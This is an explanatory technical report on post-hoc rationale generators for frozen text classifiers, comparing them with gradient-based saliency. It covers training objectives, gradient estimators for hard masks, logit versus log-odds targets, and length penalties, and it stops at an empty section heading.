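# Post-hoc rationale generators for a frozen classifier, and their relation to gradient-based saliency

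## A frozen classifier and a second network that highlights its evidence

A post-hoc rationale generator is a neural network that helps explain a fully trained classifier by picking out the few parts of an input that count most towards a chosen class. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how to show people why a model produced a given output. The idea applies to both text and images.

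Suppose a sentiment classifier, which sorts texts by whether the writer is pleased, labels this restaurant review positive: "The food was wonderful and the portions were generous, but the waiter ignored us for an hour." The engineer who maintains the classifier wants to see which words support that label and which support the negative label, even though the classifier didn't choose it. A reasonable answer would highlight "food was wonderful" for positive and "waiter ignored us" for negative.

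The classifier first cuts the review into tokens, here words and punctuation marks, and represents token $k$ by a vector $x_k$, a list of numbers. This review has $K = 19$ tokens. From the vectors the network computes one raw score for each class $c$, the logit $f_c(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

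Logits of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative give probabilities of about 82% and 18%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. A classifier is frozen when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. To train a generator against a frozen classifier, we run inputs through the classifier and compute gradients through it, but update only the generator's weights.

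A mask assigns each token a value $m_k$, and the classifier receives $m_k x_k$ in place of the token's vector $x_k$. A value of 1 keeps the token, and a value of 0 replaces its vector with zeros. The rationale is the set of tokens that the mask keeps, offered as evidence for a class.

In principle, one could try every mask and pick the one that gives the best score for the fewest words. For 19 tokens, that takes $2^{19}$ runs of the classifier, a little over half a million. The beer reviews in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) average 145 words, and a review of that length would take $2^{145}$ runs, more than $10^{43}$. A generator avoids this search by using a network that takes the text as input and outputs a mask.

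### Three ways to obtain a highlight

Lei and colleagues trained their generator together with the network that makes the prediction. In this select-then-predict model, the generator selects words from the text, and the predictor (which they call the encoder) receives only those words. They required a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their loss function adds the squared error of the prediction made from the rationale to penalties for the number of selected words and for breaks in the selection. They trained the generator using only the reviews' ratings as labels, without any correct rationales.

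For the beer's appearance, 96% of the words the best generator selected were in sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. A baseline that used attention weights (the weights a network uses to mix information from different words) reached 81% with selections of about the same length.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out the advantage of this arrangement in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. However complicated the predictor is, it receives only the words shown to the user. But joint training is awkward because each word must be either kept or dropped entirely. Lei and colleagues therefore had to sample masks and average the resulting gradient estimates, a procedure that Jain and colleagues describe as noisy and sensitive to its settings. To avoid it, Jain and colleagues use one model to score the words, for instance by its gradients, a simple rule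 to turn the scores into a snippet, and a separate classifier trained only on snippets.

The guarantee in their scheme covers only the last classifier, which saw nothing but the snippet. It does not extend to the model that supplied the scores, and Jain and colleagues state that those scores need not be faithful to that model. Select-then-predict models in general have the same limit. They produce a new classifier with rationales attached, which is of little help to someone who has to explain a classifier already in use. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) lists degraded classification among the common faults of the approach, along with the risk that the generator passes the label to the predictor through which words it selects.

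Post-hoc methods first train a classifier on full texts in the ordinary way, then freeze it and fit a generator to it. This cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier does not change.

However, whether a highlight explains the frozen classifier depends on more than the freezing. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four training regimes according to which networks are trained and what target they are trained towards. Its "selector" is what this report calls a generator.

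| Regime | What trains | Target | What the highlight explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | Selector and classifier | True labels | The new model itself |
| Fixed-classifier in-situ | Selector only | True labels | Selector and classifier taken together |
| Self post-hoc | Selector only | The frozen classifier's output on the full input | The frozen classifier |
| Surrogate post-hoc | Selector and a stand-in classifier | The frozen classifier's output on the full input | The frozen classifier, by way of the stand-in |

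In the fixed-classifier row, the classifier is frozen, but a selector trained towards the true labels can lower its loss by picking words that correct the classifier's mistakes. The resulting map then no longer describes how the classifier works by itself. A generator trained to raise a class logit doesn't fit any of the rows exactly. It trains alone against a frozen classifier, as in the self post-hoc regime, but its target is whichever class the user names, including one the classifier did not predict.

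Brinner and Zarrieß's own model falls between these approaches. A single network classifies the full text and outputs a mask for each class in the same pass. Training never updates the network to classify the masked texts better, which is meant to ensure that the rationales explain the classification without influencing it. However, the network is not frozen, because the masks and the classification share its weights and are trained together.

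Gradient-based saliency trains nothing at all. It takes the frozen classifier and one input, and computes how the logit responds to small changes in that input. Three variants matter here:

- The plain gradient, $\partial f_c / \partial x_k$, is the list of rates at which the logit of class $c$ changes as each number in token $k$'s vector changes.
- Gradient × input multiplies that gradient by the vector itself and sums the products, $x_k^\top \, \partial f_c / \partial x_k$, which gives one signed score per token.
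- Integrated gradients is the same product with the gradient averaged along a straight path from an empty input, for text usually all zero vectors, to the real one.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate the averaging with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, although $x$ is clearly the reason the output is 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the integrated gradients of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the empty one.

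For the restaurant review, the sign of a score matters as much as its size. To a first approximation, a positive gradient × input for "wonderful" means the word pushes the logit up, and a negative score for "ignored" means it pushes the logit down. Many published saliency maps discard the sign. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses the absolute value of the gradient, and the survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) takes the absolute value even of gradient × input. Such a map shows which words the logit is sensitive to, but not whether each word raises or lowers it.

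### What a post-hoc rationale leaves open

The frozen classifier received all 19 tokens when it labelled the review. A highlight made afterwards can be wrong about how the classifier reached that label.

Li and colleagues gave the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but the saliency map put all the weight on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie". When they ran "though the plot is interesting" through the network by itself, the network confidently classified it as positive. So it must have relied on "I hate the movie" to classify the full sentence. Li and colleagues attributed the failure to the saliency method, because a first derivative only roughly approximates a network that is far from linear.

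A generated rationale is open to the same doubt. Suppose the generator returns "food was wonderful" for the positive class, and running the classifier on those three words, with zeros everywhere else, gives a high positive logit. That logit is for a different input from the full review. The classifier might score "food was wonderful" highly in isolation even if its decision on the full review depends mostly on "generous". Showing that the fragment explains the original decision takes a further argument or test.

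*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a Friday tend to be negative. A faithful rationale for the negative class will highlight "Friday", which looks absurd but helps the engineer find the fault. If the rationale highlights "waiter ignored us" instead, readers will find it convincing and the fault will stay hidden.

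Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They also use a thought experiment to argue against judging explanations by how well they help people. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

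They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human annotations of the "right" words, because these measure plausibility. The tests must instead examine the classifier's behaviour, for example by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes. This matters for the evidence on post-hoc generators because the 2019 experiments scored them against human annotations and human guesses.

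Jacovi and Goldberg hold that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified, including those made for select-then-predict models. They do not expect any method to pass a strict test. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, by task or by type of input, rather than a yes-or-no judgment. That seems the only workable standard for a method that outputs only a handful of words.

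### Where the class-logit generator comes from

Post-hoc generators predate the version that raises a class logit. Senetaire and colleagues classify L2X, a 2018 method that selects the features most informative about the classifier's output, as one of them. Such a method makes one selection per input, so for the restaurant review it would select the praise and complaint together or leave one of them out.

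*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for producing a separate rationale for each class. The method trains generators in competition with networks that try to tell rationales for the true class from rationales for the wrong one. The model of Lei and colleagues could not serve as a baseline for the losing class, because it produces rationales only for the label it predicts. Chang, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a baseline called POST-EXP, for post-explanation, which is almost exactly what the engineer at the start of this section asked for. It consists of a classifier trained on full texts and then frozen, plus two generators, one for the negative class and one for the positive. Each generator is trained to maximise the logit of its own class, with penalties on the length and fragmentation of the selection,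 and it returns a rationale for that class whatever the review's true label.

The paper describes POST-EXP in one short paragraph, which ends by calling the procedure "closely related to gradient-based explanations" and citing Li and colleagues, without a derivation. The link is less obvious than the remark suggests. Li and colleagues start with a linear approximation of the class score, but they report saliency as the absolute value of the gradient, which drops its sign. A generator that has to raise a logit must distinguish the tokens that push it up from those that push it down. If the two methods are related, it must be through the linear approximation, which keeps the sign.

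## The training objective: raising one class logit

Chang and colleagues describe the POST-EXP objective only in words. As a formula, training looks for the generator weights $\theta_c$ that maximise

$$J_c(\theta_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim g_{\theta_c}(x)}\Big[ f_c(m \odot x) - \lambda_1\,\Omega_{\text{sparse}}(m) - \lambda_2\,\Omega_{\text{cont}}(m) \Big]$$

Here $g_{\theta_c}$ is the generator for class $c$, and $m \odot x$ is the masked text, in which token $k$ has the vector $m_k x_k$. The outer average is over texts. The inner average is over masks and matters only if the generator chooses masks at random. The sparsity penalty $\Omega_{\text{sparse}}$ penalizes length, and the continuity penalty $\Omega_{\text{cont}}$ penalizes fragmentation. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these penalties against the logit.

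The true label doesn't appear in this formula, so training needs texts but no labels. Chang and colleagues therefore trained the POST-EXP generators directly on the reviews they were going to evaluate, while every other network in their comparison learned from a separate training set. They had no correct rationales to check progress against, so they fixed training in advance at around 15 passes through the data, roughly the number that the model of Lei and colleagues needed to predict well.

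### One training step

Take the restaurant review and the generator for the positive class. In Chang and colleagues' design, the generator consists of a layer of word vectors, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions) and a linear layer. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The generator takes in the 19 tokens and outputs a score $a_k$ for each, say 1.2 for "wonderful" and −0.8 for "waiter".
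2. A threshold converts the scores into a mask. Tokens with a score above 0 get $m_k = 1$, and the rest get $m_k = 0$.
3. The frozen classifier runs on the masked text and outputs the positive logit. Subtracting the penalties gives the value of the objective.
4. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, computes how the logit changes with each mask value:

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m_k} = x_k^\top \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial (m_k x_k)}$$

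5. The chain rule continues from the mask values to the scores and from the scores to the generator's weights. The optimiser updates those weights and leaves the classifier's weights alone.

The expression in step 4 has the same form as gradient × input, except that the gradient is computed on the masked text instead of the full text.

Step 5 doesn't work as it stands, because of the threshold. Raising the score of "wonderful" from 1.2 to 1.3 leaves its mask value at 1 and the logit unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) explains that a binary output has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and an infinite one at the threshold, so no gradient gets through and the generator's weights would never change.

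### Getting a gradient through a hard mask

The simplest solution is to drop the threshold and use $m_k = \sigma(a_k)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. But a mask value of 0.1 doesn't remove a word. The classifier still receives the word's vector, pointing in the same direction at a tenth of its length, and later layers can amplify it. For this reason, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) treats any non-zero mask value as a leak of information. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train by gradient while keeping masks hard or nearly hard.

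**Score-function estimators.** One can make the choice random, so that the generator keeps token $k$ with probability $q_k = \sigma(a_k)$. Each mask is still all-or-nothing, but the average result changes smoothly with the score. Write $J(1)$ and $J(0)$ for the objective with token $k$ kept and removed, with the rest of the mask the same. The average is $q_k J(1) + (1-q_k)J(0)$, and its derivative with respect to the score is

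$$q_k(1-q_k)\,[J(1) - J(0)]$$

Computing this derivative directly takes two classifier runs per token for each random setting of the other tokens. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs only one run for the whole text. It samples a mask, computes the objective $J$, and uses $(m_k - q_k)J$ as the estimate for each token. Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected value of each estimate equals the exact derivative.

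Single estimates can be far off, though. If $q_k = 0.4$, $J(1) = 2.0$ and $J(0) = 0.5$, the exact derivative is 0.36, but the estimate is 1.2 when the sampled mask keeps the token and −0.2 when it doesn't. Their expected value is 0.36, but 60% of draws have the wrong sign. Adding 100 to every logit wouldn't change how useful the token is, but it would change the two estimates to 61.2 and −40.2.

The usual remedy is to subtract a constant $b$, called a baseline, from $J$. The result, $(m_k - q_k)(J - b)$, has the same average for any $b$. In the example, both draws give exactly 0.36 when $b = 1.4$. With 19 tokens, a baseline only partly helps, because $J$ also varies with the other 18 random choices and no constant can cancel that variation.

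The **straight-through estimator** keeps the hard mask when running the classifier, but replaces the threshold's derivative with 1 when computing gradients. The score $a_k$ therefore receives the same derivative that step 4 gives for the mask value. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, and Chang and colleagues use it to train their generators.

This estimate is biased, meaning its average differs from the true derivative. Bengio and colleagues say that it at least has the right sign for a single layer of binary units. A mask is a single layer, but the claim also requires the objective to only rise or only fall between the two mask values, and a deep classifier doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the logit follows $3m - 2m^2$ as a token's vector grows from nothing to full length. Keeping the token raises the logit from 0 to 1, but the slope at $m = 1$ is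 −1, so the estimator lowers the token's score until it falls below the threshold and the token leaves the rationale. At $m = 0$ the slope is 3, so the estimator raises the score again. The token can therefore keep entering and leaving the rationale.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers use "straight-through" for two estimators. One replaces the derivative with a constant, as above. The other starts from the exact formula and replaces the difference $J(1) - J(0)$ with the slope. When the keep-probability is a sigmoid, this second estimator keeps the factor $q_k(1-q_k)$. Bengio and colleagues tried both and got better results without the factor.

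**Relaxed masks.** Gumbel and hard-concrete masks make the random mask value a smooth function of the score. For a choice between keeping and dropping, the Gumbel method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_k + \log\frac{u}{1-u}}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how close the values come to 0 or 1. For any given $u$, this formula is differentiable with respect to $a_k$. However, the value never reaches 0, so no word is fully masked.

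The hard-concrete method deals with the leak by stretching the result over a slightly wider range, for instance from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clipping it to the range 0 to 1. With $a_k = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives 0.03, which becomes exactly 0 after stretching and clipping. A draw of $u = 0.7$ gives 0.92 and becomes exactly 1, while a draw of $u = 0.4$ gives a value that stays near 0.5. Only unclipped draws pass a gradient from the classifier back to the score.

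De Cao and colleagues compared hard-concrete masks with REINFORCE on sentences of up to 25 words, short enough to find the best mask by exhaustive search. They looked for the fewest words that preserve a sentiment classifier's output, and they fitted each sentence's mask separately, without a generator, to isolate the effect of the estimator. Hard-concrete masks reached the optimum for 33% of sentences, and REINFORCE with a baseline did so for 9%. Using a generator is harder because it must predict good masks from the text alone.

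The estimators have no settled ranking across tasks. Bengio and colleagues tested theirs on a network that classifies handwritten digits, in which binary gates switched hidden units on and off. Straight-through gates gave a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for gates trained with the unbiased estimator, which also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network's. *MuProp* (2015), which introduces a different unbiased estimator, reports clearly better results than straight-through on some tasks.

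The choice also affects how much results vary between random seeds. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) trained select-then-predict models with five seeds per method. On hotel reviews, REINFORCE with a baseline had an average F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.56, and single runs ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. Models with HardKuma masks, another stretched-and-clipped kind, averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. But on beer reviews, some HardKuma runs collapsed and selected no words. The REINFORCE and Gumbel models also tended to collapse, selecting either no words or the whole text.

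Guerreiro and Martins' own method avoids sampling by computing the mask as the solution to a small optimisation problem with a built-in limit on length. The gradients through this step are exact, and the method's scores on hotel reviews ranged only from 0.90 to 0.92. In all these models, the predictor was learning at the same time as the generator. A frozen classifier removes that source of instability, so a post-hoc generator's scores may well vary less, but it would still be unwise to trust a rationale from a single training run.

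### Logit, log-odds or probability

All of these estimators would work equally well with a target other than $f_c$. The obvious candidates are the probability $p_c$, its logarithm, and the log-odds against another class $r$. The log-odds $\log(p_c/p_r)$ equal $f_c - f_r$ because the softmax denominator cancels. The table gives the gradient of each target, where $\nabla f_j$ is the gradient of class $j$'s logit with respect to the input or the mask.

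| Target | In terms of logits | Gradient | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $f_c$ | $\nabla f_c$ | None |
| Log-odds against $r$ | $f_c - f_r$ | $\nabla f_c - \nabla f_r$ | None |
| Log-probability | $f_c - \log\sum_j \exp f_j$ | $\nabla f_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$ | 0 |
| Probability | $\exp f_c \,/ \sum_j \exp f_j$ | $p_c\,\big(\nabla f_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j\big)$ | 1 |

The logit is the only target whose gradient leaves out the other classes. Suppose that keeping "waiter" raises the positive logit by 1.5 and the negative logit by 2.0, because both happy and unhappy customers write about waiters, and that keeping "generous" raises the positive logit by 1.0 and lowers the negative one by 0.5. A generator that maximises the positive logit will choose "waiter" over "generous", even though keeping "waiter" lowers the log-odds of the positive label by 0.5 and keeping "generous"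 raises them by 1.5.

With only two classes, the other three targets differ less than they appear to in the table. The gradient of the log-probability simplifies to $(1-p_c)(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_r)$ and that of the probability to $p_c(1-p_c)(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_r)$, so both point in the same direction as the gradient of the log-odds. All three targets also rise whenever the gap $f_c - f_r$ rises, so among masks with equal penalties, the same mask is best for all three. The targets differ in how much a given increase in the gap counts relative to the penalties.

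Suppose the negative logit stays at 0 and three phrases each raise the positive logit by 2, taking it from 2 to 4, 6 and then 8. The probability of the positive class rises from 88% to 98.2%, 99.8% and then 99.97%. The first phrase raises the log-probability by 0.109, the second by 0.016 and the third by 0.002. If each phrase adds a penalty of 0.05, a generator trained on log-probability should keep only the first phrase, while one trained on the logit should keep all three.

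The better behaviour depends on what the engineer wants to find out. If she wants to know how little text makes the classifier confident, the second and third phrases are unnecessary. If she wants everything in the review that favours the positive label, "generous" belongs in the rationale even when "wonderful" is enough by itself. The log-odds also have no upper limit, so they behave like the logit here.

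For the losing class, the probability is a poor target. If the gap is −8, $p_c$ is about 0.0003, and the gradient of the probability shrinks by the same factor. A generator for the negative class would learn almost nothing from reviews that the classifier scores as strongly positive. The log-probability avoids this problem because its gradient is scaled by $1 - p_c$, which is close to 1 when the class is unlikely and approaches 0 only when the class is nearly certain. Some masking networks for images use the log-probability or the equivalent cross-entropy loss.

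### Three extra points for every "the"

The logit has a further weakness that doesn't depend on any particular word's meaning. Build a second classifier from the restaurant classifier by adding 3 to every class logit for each "the" in the input:

$$f'_j(x) = f_j(x) + 3\,n(x)$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of times "the" occurs. The review contains three of them, so its logits go from 2.0 and 0.5 to 11.0 and 9.5. The gap is still 1.5, and the probabilities are still 82% and 18%. The same holds for every other text and for every masked version of every text. No test that looks only at predictions could tell the two classifiers apart.

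A logit-maximising generator nonetheless produces different rationales for them. In the second classifier, each "the" that the mask keeps adds 3 to the objective. If "wonderful" adds 1.5 and no other word adds more, the generator should select every "the" first. If the mask can keep four words and the continuity penalty is small enough to allow scattered words, the generator would return the three occurrences of "the" and one word of real evidence. The generator for the negative class would start with the same three words. A generator that maximises log-odds would return the same rationale for both classifiers, because the 3 appears in both logits and cancels.

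Gradient-based saliency on the logit fails in the same way. Suppose the second classifier counts "the" with a vector $v$ whose product $v^\top x_k$ is 1 for "the" and 0 for every other word in the review. Every logit's gradient at every token then changes by $3v$. For each logit, gradient × input and integrated gradients both go up by 3 at each "the" and stay the same everywhere else.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state that adding any single function $g(x)$ to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves the predictions and the training loss unchanged. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

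Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this with VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They increased every logit by ten times the summed activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, which left the output probabilities unchanged. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to draw a heat map over the image. The highlighted area moved to the upper left corner when they computed the map from the logit, for both the football and maze classes. Maps computed from the probability didn't change.

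Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could plant such a change in a public model to undermine confidence in the model, and that the change would be hard to notice. They also think it could arise by accident, because the training loss doesn't depend on the shared term, so training can't correct it. They tested only a deliberately altered network on a few example images, which shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

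Some of the shared term in an ordinary classifier is accidental. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, $f_j = w_j^\top h + b_j$, where $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, and for one text its gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $(p_j - t_j)h$, where $t_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never moves the average of the vectors $w_j$ from its random starting value. The product of that average and $h$ is part of every logit but does not affect any prediction. To check how much this matters, an engineer can compute the average of the class logits for each of many masked versions of a text. If that average varies much less than the gap between the classes, the plain logit is fairly safe to use.

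### A defence of the logit, and later replies

Given that logit gradients could be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret ask why they usually look sensible. Their answer starts from another way to write the logit:

$$f_c(x) = \log p_c(x) + \log \sum_j \exp f_j(x)$$

They interpret the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density for the input and the class together. On this view, the second term measures how typical the input is of the data, whatever its class. A mask can raise the logit by making the class more likely or by making the masked text look more typical.

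They hypothesised that logit gradients look sensible to the extent that this implicit density matches the real data. To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that improves the match, and the gradient maps became more structured and explained more. Worsening the match had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy on a 100-class image collection from 78.0% to 72.2%. They conjectured that ordinary training also improves the match somewhat, though it isn't designed to.

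If that is right, the shared term in a normal classifier is informative, and a plain-logit rationale is unlikely to consist mostly of words like "the". But the term describes what the data look like, and the engineer asked why the classifier preferred one label to another. Srinivas and Fleuret draw the same distinction for tests that delete pixels and measure how much the output drops. They recommend measuring the drop in probability or accuracy, because a drop in the logit reflects the implicit density.

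Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mostly favor probabilities. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that take the gradient at a single point, where a confident prediction can leave almost no gradient. They expect methods that average gradients along a path to be more robust with probabilities. They also tried log-probabilities and in most cases saw little difference from probabilities. For a map made from a single gradient, the two can differ only in scale, because $\nabla \log p_c = \nabla p_c / p_c$. When training a generator, the factor $1/p_c$ matters because it changes how much each text counts and how large the logit term is relative to the penalties.

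*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) explains what Grad-CAM gains from using a class's probability instead of its logit. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the map for a class's probability equals a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and each rival's. In the image version of the "waiter" example, the class's logit map highlights a region that really belongs to a rival, and subtracting the rival's map removes it.

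The experimental results don't fully match the theory. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that Grad-CAM and related methods tend to do better with probabilities, path-averaging methods tend to do better with logits, and plain gradient methods fluctuate between the two. The results for the first two groups are the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas recommend. These studies compared gradient-based maps, not trained generators, so the argument against using the plain logit to train a generator relies on the algebra.

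De Cao and colleagues use a target that doesn't require choosing among class scores. Their method removes as many tokens as it can while keeping the classifier's output distribution within a set distance of its output on the full text. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and the objective doesn't reward making the classifier more confident than it was on the full text. However, the method explains only the output the classifier gave, so it can't produce a separate rationale for the negative class when the classifier labelled the review positive.

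For class-wise rationales, the smallest fix to POST-EXP is to replace $f_c$ with $f_c - f_r$. With more than two classes, one can instead subtract the average of all the logits from $f_c$; for two classes, this gives half the log-odds. Some two-class classifiers compute a single output $s$ and use $\sigma(s)$ as the probability of the positive class. They need no fix, because $s$ is already the log-odds.

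## The sparsity and continuity penalties

Whether a generator raises the logit or the log-odds, nothing in the score itself keeps the rationale short. Any word with even a slight positive effect would go in. The two penalties in the objective prevent this, and Chang and colleagues write them as

$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\Big]-\alpha\right| \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=2}^{K}|m_k-m_{k-1}|\Big]$$

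The sparsity penalty is $\lambda_1$ times the distance between the average share of words kept and a target share $\alpha$. The continuity penalty is $\lambda_2$ times the number of places where a kept word is next to a removed one. POST-EXP uses the same form of penalties as Chang and colleagues' own adversarial method.

The first term takes the absolute value after averaging, so the penalty depends on the average rationale length over all texts, not on the length of each rationale separately.

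### What one more word costs

A sparsity penalty subtracts $p$ from the objective for each additional token kept. Without a continuity penalty, keeping a token improves the objective only if it raises the score by more than $p$.

Take a shorter review, "Service slow but food wonderful and cheap." Suppose that each token the mask keeps adds a fixed amount to the positive logit:

| Token | service | slow | but | food | wonderful | and | cheap | full stop |
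|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

No deep classifier is exactly additive, since the effect of "wonderful" depends on whether "not" comes before it, but assuming additivity lets us work out the best mask by hand. At $p = 0.3$, "wonderful" adds a net 1.7 and "cheap" adds a net 0.5, while every other token's penalty exceeds what it adds. The best rationale is therefore "wonderful" and "cheap", with a total of 2.2.

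In the 2019 form, the effect of selecting another token on the penalty depends on whether the average share of selected tokens is above or below the target. If the average runs over $N$ texts of $K$ tokens, selecting one more token in one text changes the average share by $1/(NK)$. The token's effect on the average logit is also divided by $N$, so $N$ cancels when the two effects are compared. Each further token then adds $\lambda_1/K$ to the penalty when the average is above the target and subtracts $\lambda_1/K$ when it is below.

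Below the target, the penalty rewards each additional token, which causes padding. Suppose the contributions to the negative logit are the same numbers with opposite signs, so that "slow" adds 1.5 and "wonderful" subtracts 2.0. Apply the penalty to this review alone, with $\lambda_1 = 2.4$ and a target of 50%, or four tokens. Each selected token then increases the penalty by 0.3 above the target and reduces it by 0.3 below. After selecting "slow", the generator for the negative class still gains 0.3 from each of "service", "and" and the full stop, which contribute nothing to the logit. With a target of five tokens, it would also select "but", because the reward of 0.3 exceeds the loss of 0.1 from the logit.

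Chang and colleagues found that their adversarial method sometimes padded its rationales for beer reviews with words about the wrong aspect of the beer to meet the sparsity target, which lowered its precision.

Averaging over texts reduces the problem. Suppose a batch consists of two eight-token texts and the target is 25%, or four tokens out of sixteen. One text has four tokens worth 1.0 each, and the other has no evidence. The best solution keeps four tokens of the first text and none of the second, so the shares are 50% and 0%. If the first text had only two useful tokens, the generator would have to select two neutral ones to reach the target. The number of neutral tokens selected from a text can therefore depend on the other texts in its batch.

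The average also doesn't determine the split between classes. Chang and colleagues tried five values for each of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\alpha$, and looked for settings at which the factual rationales for Amazon reviews came within two percentage points of 20% of the text. POST-EXP's factual rationales contained 20.2% of the words for books and 18.6% for electronics. Its counterfactual rationales, whose length the search didn't control, contained 27.9% and 15.3%. Any comparison between factual and counterfactual rationales has to account for this difference in length.

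### Other ways to set the length

Lei and colleagues train their model with an L1 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each selected word. The penalty sets no target length, so the rationale grows with the amount of evidence in the text and is empty when there is none.

In their version of that model, Jain and colleagues changed this penalty to $\lambda_1 \max(0,\, n/K - d)$, where $n$ is the number of kept tokens and $d$ is the permitted share. The penalty is zero up to that share, and each additional token adds $\lambda_1/K$. Unlike the 2019 form, it applies to each text separately and never rewards padding.

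Guerreiro and Martins use a hard budget, which limits the rationale to a fixed percentage of the text. They set it at 10% for beer reviews, 15% for hotel reviews and 20% for three other collections.

LimitedInk is a select-then-predict model that Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built for a study with human readers, *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* It sorts the mask values by size, then penalises the distance between the sorted list and a template with the desired number of ones and zeros everywhere else. This matters when masks can take fractional values. Four tokens at 0.5 have the same sum as two tokens at 1, so a penalty on the average is the same for both, but LimitedInk's penalty can distinguish them because their sorted lists differ. The technique comes from image masks, where it fixes the area that the mask keeps.

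The table shows each form applied to the eight-token review, without a continuity penalty. The flat penalty is 0.3 per token. The other forms have a target or limit of four tokens. $\lambda_1$ is 2.4 in the forms that use it, and the sorted-mask penalty has a large weight.

| Form | Price below the target | Price above it | Positive rationale | Negative rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge (L1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | wonderful, cheap | slow |
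| 2019 form, this text alone | −0.3 | 0.3 | but, food, wonderful, cheap | service, slow, and, full stop |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.3 | but, food, wonderful, cheap | slow |
| Hard budget | 0 | No further token allowed | but, food, wonderful, cheap | slow |
| Sorted mask | Negative | Positive | but, food, wonderful, cheap | service, slow, and, full stop |

The hinge and the budget don't penalize the first four tokens, so they allow weak evidence such as "but" as long as there is room. Neutral tokens don't affect either one, so a generator might still include some.

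When nothing in a review supports the negative label, the right answer for the engineer is an empty rationale. The flat penalty allows this, whereas the forms that reward a minimum length discourage it. The drawback of the flat penalty is that it is in units of the classifier's score. Doubling all of a classifier's logits doubles every contribution, so the same penalty weight gives longer rationales. The engineer would have to reset the weight for each classifier, whereas a 10% limit on rationale length means the same for all of them.

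### What a break in the text costs

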